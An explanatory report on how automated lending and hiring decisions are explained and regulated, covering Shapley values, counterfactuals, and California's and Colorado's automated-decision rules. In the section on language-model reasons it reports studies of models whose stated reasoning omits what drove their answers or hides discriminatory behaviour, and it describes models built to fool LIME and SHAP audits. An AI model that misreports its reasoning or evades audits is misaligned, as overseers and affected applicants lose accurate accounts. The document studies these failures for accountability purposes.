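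2. Replace the reference applicant's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors.
4. Average the changes for each factor.

Suppose a model gives 160 points to a reference applicant with a long career and low debt. A short career alone lowers the score to 150, and high debt alone lowers it to 140. An applicant with both gets only 100, because the model treats the combination as especially risky.

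| Order of replacement | Change from short career | Change from high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Career first, then debt | −10 | −50 |
| Debt first, then career | −40 | −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −25 | −35 |

The two values add up to the full difference of 60 points, which is one advantage of the method. With 20 factors, there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so software uses shortcuts or estimates.

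A lender that uses Shapley values must still choose a comparison. If it applies them to the three-factor points table above, they reproduce the shortfalls, and the main reason again depends on which average the lender uses as the reference.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) discusses another problem, caused by correlated factors. Some versions of the method fill in the factors not yet replaced with values that usually go together in real data. These versions can assign part of the blame to a factor the model never uses. If a model uses income but not zip code, and people in some zip codes earn less, zip code could appear as a reason. A lender who listed it in a notice would violate Regulation B, which allows only factors that the system actually scored.

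A counterfactual explanation shows people how they could get a different result, rather than dividing the lost points among factors. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Software makes small changes to the applicant's details, checks the model's answer each time, and looks for the closest version that passes. In the example above, with a pass mark of 150, lower debt alone would be enough. A longer career alone would raise the score only to 140, even though its Shapley value is 25 of the 60 lost points.

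Which change counts as smallest depends on how the software compares a year of employment with $1,000 of debt, and several changes may be equally small. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), warn that such advice may not correspond to any action a person can take. Changing one thing often changes another. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income, for instance, also resets their length of employment. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time they apply again.

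### How often explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same model. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using data that included a standard set of credit records. The methods often differed on which factors mattered most and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed had met this problem in their work. They had no agreed way to settle it, and some trusted the method they liked best.

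Evidence from lending is more encouraging. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research organization FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested explanation software from seven companies on credit models. Some of the tools reliably identified factors that drove the models' refusals, but no tool did best on every task. A lender can therefore comply with the law using a complex model, but it has to test even a popular explanation tool on its own model, as the CFPB recommended in its 2022 footnote.

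A basic test of an explanation is to change the main factor it lists and see whether the score changes as much as it should if the explanation is right. If a notice gives debt as the main reason for a low score, but the score barely changes when the lender enters a lower debt, the notice is probably wrong.

### Reasons given by language models

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, but it produces that explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the answer. It is still tempting for a bank or an employer to use because it is fluent enough to go straight into a letter.

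Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a simple example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

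In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks studied hiring, which is closer to the decisions that the law regulates. They asked several leading models to screen job applicants. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex. The models favored Black and female candidates, but an employer that checked only their written reasoning would have found no sign of discrimination.

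The frequency of unfaithful reasoning varies by model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested whether models would give contradictory answers to reversed versions of a question and justify both. GPT-4o mini did so in 13% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in 0.04%. All of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, and a lender would need to test the model it uses.

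People also misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) described experiments in which people confidently explained their choices but missed what had influenced them. Regulation B leaves room for this error in loan officers' explanations, since the stated reasons only have to relate to factors the officers actually reviewed. But a lender can test a model much more thoroughly than a person, by running the same application a thousand times with one detail changed. The results are better evidence of the model's reasons than an explanation generated by the model.

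### Whether explanations help people

Experiments have often found that explanations make people more trusting, although supporters expect them to help people notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, many of whom estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see exactly how the model calculated a price, and others saw only its answer. Seeing the calculation helped people predict what a simple model would do, but it made them worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

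In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

Explanations can help if they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), gave people mazes to solve with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made it much easier to check the AI's answer, people followed fewer wrong answers.

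This is a reason for some optimism about adverse action notices. The experiments mostly concern people who use AI to make a decision and often know less than the software. But rejected borrowers know their own circumstances, so if a notice cites a missed payment on a loan they never took out, they can spot the error at once. A reason such as "insufficient projected income" is much harder to check, so the specific wording that the CFPB asked for in 2023 would also help borrowers find mistakes.

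There is good evidence that credit reports contain errors worth finding. For a 2012 study for Congress, the FTC had about 1,000 consumers review their credit reports with expert help. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. Most people lack such help, and the study did not test whether an adverse action notice would have prompted consumers to check their reports.

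There is less evidence on contesting decisions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a fictional loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, while a chance to appeal made the process seem fairer. Because the study only measured opinions, it cannot show whether explanations help anyone win an appeal. It does suggest that people value a right to contest a decision separately from hearing the reasons for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the reasons, but not to reconsider the decision.

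### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies' common objection that explanations would reveal trade secrets is weak against adverse action notices, which list a few factors and none of the weights or formulas. Lenders have sent these notices for decades and still compete on their scoring methods.

The objection is stronger for counterfactuals, because each one helps show the line between approval and refusal. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) that someone who collects enough of them can build a close copy of the model. But an ordinary applicant gets only one letter. A lender that offers instant explanations online can limit how many each person requests, and it can show a regulator the full model in confidence.

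Another worry is that people will use explanations to game the system, but whether this matters depends on the factor. Someone who responds to a notice by paying down their debts becomes a safer borrower, which is what the lender wants, while someone who starts buying groceries at a different shop may raise their score without becoming better able to repay. A lender worried about this could rely less on factors like where people shop, which are also the ones applicants find most baffling.

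Gaming is a more serious concern in fraud detection, where criminals could use a precise explanation to avoid being caught. In the *Blueprint*, the White House accepted that companies might need to simplify explanations because of the risk of fraud, as long as they did so in a scientifically supportable way.

Giving no explanation also does harm. NCLC describes customers whose banks suddenly froze their accounts, often without saying why or giving them a chance to respond. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed, relying largely on an automated fraud detection system. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act did not entitle them to reasons, because an ordinary bank account is not credit. A bank could tell such a customer which deposit caused the freeze and what proof would release the money, without revealing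 how the software flagged the deposit. The law sometimes limits even this, because a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report with the government.

### False reassurance and simpler models

An explanation can also make a bad system look acceptable. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but looked harmless when explained with two popular methods. Both methods feed a model many artificial cases. The researchers' models detected those cases and used a harmless factor to decide them, while still discriminating against real people.

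Few lenders are likely to attempt such a trick, but even an honest notice can conceal discrimination, because it concerns only one person. "Length of employment" may be the true reason for every refusal and still exclude one group far more than another. Detecting this requires comparing results across many applicants, so explanations cannot replace statistical tests for bias.

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by using only models that need no separate explanation. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an explanation that perfectly matched a complex model would have to be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Rudin prefers models simple enough for people to follow directly. In the *Blueprint*, the White House similarly called for "only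 fully transparent models" in high-risk settings such as criminal justice.

The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate, which hurts borrowers as well as banks. With a complex model, a lender might find evidence that someone with little credit history is a good risk, and that person would probably rather be approved without an explanation than refused with a good one. But the loss of accuracy can be small. Chen, Rudin and colleagues, in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), built a transparent model for a set of real credit applications that was about as accurate as the complex ones they tried. This was only one dataset, and other lenders may find a larger gap. Each lender can measure the gap by building both kinds of model on its own records, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the comparison before accepting that a complex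 model is necessary.

Simple models cannot replace language models for reading letters or bank statements. But a lender could limit the language model to extracting facts, such as monthly income and rent, and base the decision on a transparent score. The notice could then cite a figure that the applicant can check against their payslip.

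## When a machine counts as making the decision

A lender that uses a language model only to copy figures from payslips has used AI to process the application, but few people would say the AI made the decision. Every law that requires notice or an explanation therefore needs a threshold for how much software must contribute to a decision before the duty applies. New York City's hiring law sets a high threshold, and employers can arrange their procedures to stay below it. Illinois's hiring law sets a very low one, which can produce notices that tell people little.

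Two broader sets of rules begin on January 1, 2027. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Colorado's law covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision.

### Two tests

In California, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a human reviewer counts as involved only if the reviewer:

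- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

An employee who clicks "approve" without looking at anything else fails this test, so the decision counts as automated under the law. An earlier draft of the regulations, from November 2024, would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that part after businesses objected.

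The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT much more broadly, as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. But the law imposes duties only if the output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The statute's examples of such influence include ranking or scoring people and narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

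California's test depends mainly on the human's role in the decision, and Colorado's on the effect of the software's output. Suppose a hiring manager interviews a candidate, studies a work sample and gives some weight to an AI score. California's rules would not apply because the manager was properly involved, but Colorado's law might well apply because the score could have changed the result.

### Which decisions and companies are covered

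| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment, health care | The same fields, plus insurance and essential government services |
| Kind of decision | Providing or denying something in these fields | Access, eligibility, selection and pay, plus prices or terms likely to seriously limit access |
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle a lot of personal data or live mainly from selling or sharing it | Anyone doing business in the state who develops or deploys a covered system, including small firms and nonprofits |
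| Main exclusions | Advertising; basic software, such as firewalls and spreadsheets, that does not replace human decisions | Advertising; fraud prevention; tools that only summarize or organize information; most health care providers and many insurers |

California's employment rules cover independent contractors, while Colorado's cover only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. A delivery driver who applies to work as a contractor may therefore have rights in California but not in Colorado.

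Colorado's SB 26-189 lists health care and insurance among its fields, but patients and policyholders may get little from it. Hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA are exempt from nearly all of its duties except when they make employment decisions. They owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus some further disclosures if software helps decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination automatically comply with SB 26-189 in their insurance business.

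The exclusion for summaries will cause disputes. A language model that lists each applicant's past jobs for a recruiter is exempt, but if it adds that someone "seems like a weak fit", it has made an inference about a person and the exclusion no longer clearly applies. The state's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, defined an inference in its August 2026 draft rules to include any opinion or characterization by the software.

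SB 26-189 excludes a chatbot that gives people information if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. Suppose a landlord pastes ten rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot of this kind and asks which tenant to accept. The landlord intends to use it for a consequential decision and would probably count as a deployer. The chatbot's developer would probably have no duties under the law, because the developer duties apply only to systems that the developer sold or set up for such decisions.

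### What California requires

Before a California business uses ADMT for a significant decision, it must complete a risk assessment that documents the benefits and the risks to people's privacy. Under the regulations, the goal of the assessment is to restrict or stop the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits. This duty began in January 2026, but businesses that were already using such a system have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. Businesses send summary information to the privacy agency and must provide the full report if the agency or the attorney general asks for it, but applicants don't see the report.

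The business must then give a prominent notice before or when it collects the personal information it plans to process. This notice must be much more detailed than the single sentence that many notice laws accept. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business must describe the kinds of personal information that affect the output, how it uses the output, what role a human plays, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. It must also explain people's rights and state that it may not retaliate against anyone who uses them.

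People can opt out of ADMT, and the business must then use an alternative process, but the exceptions are wide. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer or school does not have to offer one if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants would perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay.

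Most hiring software is supposed to predict performance, so many employers will rely on the second exception. They will also be the first to judge whether their own software works and does not discriminate. Applicants cannot easily check this, and the regulations, unlike New York City's law, do not require employers to publish test results.

Finally, people can ask for information about a decision. The business must then tell them the purpose of the system, how it processed their information, what output it produced about them and how the business used that output. This is closer to an explanation than the advance notice is, but people get it only if they ask.

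### From a duty of care to a disclosure law

Colorado first passed a broad AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems used in consequential decisions, and its central requirement was a duty of care. *A Bill for an Act*, a proposal to postpone the law, reprints the duty for developers, which was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In an enforcement action, the law would have presumed that developers met this duty if they had followed its other requirements.

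Deployers had the same duty of care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the 2024 act also required annual impact assessments, risk management programs and reports of algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general. Critics said these obligations would stifle innovation. The legislature delayed the act, and Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to revise it. SB 26-189 adopted several of the group's recommendations, according to FPF, a data privacy think tank.

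Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, before the old act had taken effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) confirms that the new law repealed the old act's duty of care and its requirements for impact assessments and risk management programs.

An impact assessment would have required a company to examine a system for discrimination before and during use. Under SB 26-189, the company's main duties instead begin after a decision has gone against someone, when it reports to that person about their case. Like an adverse action notice, a report on one case cannot show a pattern across many people.

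The legislature did keep one strong provision on discrimination. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws for decisions that a covered system influences, and courts must divide the fault between them. Software vendors often try to shift such costs to their customers by contract. Under this provision, a contract cannot make one party pay damages for the other's discrimination, unless the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended and the developer had supplied the required documents.

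### What Colorado requires

Under SB 26-189, the developer must first give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring it and reviewing its results. The developer must also report important updates and supply the information the deployer needs for its own disclosures.

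Before using the system on someone, the deployer must notify them and explain how to learn more. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough, such as a link beside the button that submits a job application. This notice contains far less information than the one California requires.

Colorado's more detailed disclosure comes after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must give the person:

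- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- a simple way to ask for more, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them

A person who has had an adverse outcome can ask how to obtain the personal data used in the decision and correct factual errors in it, but cannot demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores. If software gives a tenant a poor score because it wrongly lists an eviction, the tenant can correct that record. A tenant who thinks the score is too harsh has to rely on a separate right, an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The deployer must provide this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

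Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law creates no new private right of action. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. An employer that failed to send 450 required disclosures could in theory owe $9 million if a court counted each failure as a separate violation. But the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

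### Principal reasons return in the draft rules

The statute requires deployers to describe the system's role in a decision but not to give the reasons for the decision. A landlord could apparently comply by writing that an automated score set the deposit and an employee checked it, without telling the tenant what lowered the score.

In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law tried to fill this gap with draft rules, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Deployers would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, specifically enough to be useful. "Credit score and length of employment" would be acceptable, but "internal standards" would not. If a reason was an inference, the deployer would have to identify it and the data behind it. In one of the department's examples, an employer that rejects someone because software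 inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and location has to tell them so. The deployer would also have to disclose any score that was a principal reason for the outcome.

The draft resembles the federal credit rules and revives the position of the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular on complex algorithms. A deployer would break the law if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons its system influenced an adverse decision.

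Opponents have a good legal argument against this addition. The 2024 act expressly required principal reasons, and the legislature dropped the phrase when it rewrote the law, which suggests it did not want the requirement. The attorney general can answer that the legislature told the office to write rules on what these disclosures contain and wanted consumers to receive "meaningful and understandable information". A description of the system's role without any reasons arguably fails to provide that.

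### Two readings of "materially influence"

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental, and not merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

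Suppose an employer gives an AI score 15% of the weight in a decision and the rest to an interview and a work sample. The score would count under Standard 1, because 15% is enough to decide between two close candidates. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview and work sample mattered far more. Standard 1 fits the statute's words better, since a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial.

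Under both standards, the department would presume that a ranking, score or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome matched it. It would presume the same if the software screened what the decision-maker saw. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence.

Business groups wanted a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. NetChoice, another trade association, wanted the law to apply only when a decision-maker substantially relied on the machine's output. It suggested asking whether the outcome would plausibly have been different without that output.

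The department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of October 6. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed this but objected to the presumption. It would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, so Crenshaw argued that it confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer, unlike a rejected applicant, can find out what its recruiter read.

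Crenshaw also objected to having to name every source of personal data, including data brokers and their sources, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the hearing on October 26, groups from banking, technology and other industries raised concerns about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws.

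Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. In joint comments, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but said many of its rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Standard 2 partly supports this worry, because a company can add an interview to its process, say the interview mattered far more than the score, and argue that it owes applicants no disclosure.

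The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on recruiting, says that they were not yet final in early December and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold. Staney says the adopted presumption applies when a deployer reviews a score or ranking before or during the decision. An employer can rebut it by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the software's output also counts as evidence against the presumption. Staney mentions disclosure of the system's role but not the principal reasons from the August draft.

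These conditions are close to California's three-part test for human involvement. The two states now differ more in who has to prove that a human reviewer met the conditions than in the conditions themselves. Colorado assumes that a score mattered if the employer looked at it, but California does not.

### A ranking of 500 applicants

Suppose 500 people apply for a job at a large employer. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites ten people to an interview. The applicants ranked 20th and 300th are both rejected. To compare the laws, assume that each state's law covers the employer and that the applicants live in that state.

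| | Applicant 20 | Applicant 300 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The recruiter read the application and saw the rank | Nobody read the application |
| California | Probably outside the rules, if the recruiter passed the three-part test | Probably covered |
| Colorado | Presumably covered, but the employer can try to rebut this | Covered |

Applicant 300 has the stronger claim in both states, although the employer could argue that a human made the decision by choosing to read only 50 applications. The recruiter analyzed nothing about applicant 300, and so does not seem to have been involved in that decision in California's sense. In Colorado, the ranking constrained the recruiter's options, which is one of the statute's examples of material influence.

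In California, applicant 300 can ask for the ranking and an explanation of how the employer used it. The applicant might also have had a right to opt out, but the employer will probably rely on the exception for software that only predicts performance. In Colorado, the employer must send a disclosure within 30 days. Applicant 300 can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review.

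Whether the laws cover applicant 20's rejection depends on what the recruiter did. If the recruiter read the application carefully, compared it with the job's requirements and was free to ignore the ranking, California's rules do not apply. In Colorado, the employer would need evidence of that review, such as notes made at the time. If the recruiter just invited the ten people at the top of the list, both states' laws would apply to applicant 20 as well.

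The employer could reduce the ranking's influence by shuffling the top 50 and hiding their ranks. The recruiter would then have to judge applicant 20 on the application alone, but still wouldn't read applicant 300's.

An employer may also say that applicant 300 was excluded for another reason, such as lacking a required nursing license. Crenshaw notes that under the October draft, employers could rebut the presumption by pointing to consistently applied cutoffs. This seems reasonable, because an applicant without the license would have failed under any ranking. This defense would not help an employer whose only cutoff was 50th place.

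The employer will need to notify all 500 people in advance, since it cannot know who will fall below the cutoff. In an example from Colorado's August draft, software picks ten of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer then sends notices to the other 77. With 500 people, at least 450 would also receive a notice afterward.

### When a review is commercially reasonable

If one in ten of the 450 applicants whose applications went unread asked for a human review, the employer would have 45 more applications to read, nearly as many as the recruiter read at first. SB 26-189 does not define "commercially reasonable", so an employer might argue that reviewing all 45 would not be.

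The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed factors for deciding whether a review is reasonable, including the harm to the person, the employer's size, the cost of the review and whether the outcome is reversible. The deployer would have to prove its case with specific evidence. If someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, the department would presume that a review was reasonable. Its example is a tenant who loses a lease because software counted rule violations the tenant had been cleared of. The presumption would probably not apply to someone turned down for one of many possible jobs.

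Timing is another problem, because many employers would fill the job before the review was finished. Under the adopted rules, Staney reports, an employer has to confirm a request within ten days and finish the review within 45. The August draft said that the adverse outcome should wait for the review "where possible", but an employer is unlikely to leave a post empty for six weeks because some of the 450 might complain. For applicant 300, a successful review might lead only to an apology or an invitation to apply again. A borrower is better off, because a bank that has wrongly refused a loan can still make it.

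### What makes human review more than a formality

Under these laws, a human reviewer who takes part before the decision can keep it from counting as made by a machine, and a person who reviews it afterward can correct it.

| | California's human involvement | Colorado's evidence of independent judgment | Colorado's meaningful human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the decision | Before the decision | After an adverse outcome |
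| Knowledge | Can interpret the output | Has expertise in the subject | Has training, and knows the system's purpose, limits and main factors |
| Evidence | Analyzes the output and other relevant information | Independently reviews substantial other information | Considers the available primary evidence |
| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Can conduct an independent review | Can approve, change or override the decision |
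| Further condition | None | Has enough time | Does not default to the output, and gets no help from AI |

Human approval without any review of the evidence fails all three tests. ProPublica described an example in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Over two months in 2022, doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 denials that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up routine claims. The doctors had the training and authority to disagree with the system, but at that pace they could not have considered any evidence.

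A reviewer who spends several minutes on each case and still follows the software is harder to detect. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 résumés with help from AI. Recruiters who worked with a better AI were less accurate than those who worked with a worse one, because they spent less time on the résumés and accepted the AI's recommendations more readily. This is a problem for the law because reviewers may pay less attention as hiring software improves.

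In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favored one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, even if they considered its advice poor or unimportant. Participants had the authority to overrule the AI, but this was not enough to keep its bias out of their decisions.

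Training people to use AI may protect them from its errors less than lawmakers hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a language model scored 85% on a set of diagnoses, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial was small. It also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

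The order of events seems to matter more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, such as having them decide before seeing its answer. These methods led people to accept fewer wrong answers, although people disliked the most effective methods. Under Standard 1 in Colorado's August draft, an employer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Such a record is good evidence of independence and is easier to check than a claim that someone didn't "default" to the software.

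Following the software is sometimes the right choice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If software is more accurate than a recruiter, a recruiter who often overrules it may make hiring worse. Human review is most useful when the person has information the software lacked, such as the evidence that cleared the tenant in Colorado's example.

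The Colorado Department of Law accepted this reasoning in the August draft, perhaps too readily. In another example, software denies someone a store credit card at checkout. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was below the cutoff. This makes sense for a small credit line and a simple rule. But for a complex model, checking that the software worked as designed would miss a bad design, and the statute calls for the reviewer to consider primary evidence.

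Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green also warns that nominal oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets organizations blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that human oversight of it works, before they use it. This requirement resembles the impact assessments that Colorado abandoned.

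An employer could test its own review without waiting for a law to require it. In the example above, it could pick 50 of the 450 unread applications at random, mix them with the top 50, hide the ranks and have a recruiter read them all. At five minutes each, the 50 extra applications would take a little over four hours to read, while all 450 would take more than 37. If the recruiter wanted to interview five of the 50 randomly chosen applicants, the software had probably screened out about 45 suitable people. If the recruiter wanted none of them, the employer would have some evidence that its cutoff was sound.

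## State privacy laws and the California Consumer Privacy Act

California's rules on automated decisions are regulations under a privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Legislators wrote such laws mostly with websites and advertisers in mind, but the laws apply to personal data whatever technology a business uses to process it. Developers train models on text and images about real people. Companies use models to infer facts that people never gave them, and act on those inferences when they set a price or choose a tenant.

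Language models can expose personal information by reproducing their training data or by inferring details from what people write. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages of its training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models Reddit comments and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

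Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so states have written their own. Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* counts 24 states with one as of July 2026, including Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, which all passed theirs in 2026. Some counts leave out Florida because its law mainly covers companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Louisiana's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Vermont's a year later.

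### What the CCPA requires

Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law before California's voters. According to Recording Law's *What Is CCPA?*, the legislature passed its own version, the CCPA, within days, on June 28, 2018, and Mactaggart withdrew his initiative in exchange. The act took effect in 2020, and that November voters approved a second Mactaggart initiative, Proposition 24, which added new rights and created a privacy agency. The proposition also lets the legislature amend the act only in ways that further its purpose, which makes the act unusually hard to weaken.

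The CCPA covers a for-profit company that does business in California and meets any one of these tests:

- It had revenue above $26.625 million in the previous year. Inflation should bring this figure to about $28 million at the next adjustment, in January 2027.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

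A neighborhood dentist usually meets none of the three tests, but a small company with a free game may meet the second if it sends 150,000 players' data to advertisers.

| Right | What a person can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Know | A copy of their information, and where it came from | The business must be able to verify who is asking |
| Delete | Erasure of their information | Until 2027, this covers only information the business collected from the person |
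| Correct | Correction of inaccurate information | The business can refuse if the evidence suggests the information is accurate |
| Opt out of sale or sharing | An end to sales, and to passing data on for advertising that follows people across websites | The business can still use the data itself |
| Limit use of sensitive information | Use of data such as health or precise location only for a few purposes, such as providing the service | The right does not apply if the business is not inferring characteristics about people |

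The limit on deletion has mattered because businesses often buy data about their own customers. A shop that bought an estimate of a customer's income could keep it after a deletion request. From January 1, 2027, the shop will have to delete it too, according to *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) by CalPrivacy, as the California Privacy Protection Agency now calls itself.

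Some duties apply even if no consumer makes a request. A business may collect and use only the personal information that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its stated purposes, a principle called data minimization. According to Thompson Coburn's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*, it must also assess the risks before it sells personal information or processes sensitive information, even if no automated decision follows.

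CalPrivacy and the state attorney general enforce the act. Penalties are about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation was intentional or involved a child. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches.

### Inferences, public data and trained models

The CCPA's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, behavior, intelligence or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that the right to know covers inferences a business made itself, even from public records. If a shop's model labels a customer "probably pregnant", she can ask to see the label, though the shop does not have to reveal how the model works.

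The CCPA's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, which includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public. A developer can therefore train a model on public blog posts without having any obligations to the bloggers under the CCPA. But if a company uses that model to profile one of the bloggers, the resulting inferences are personal information.

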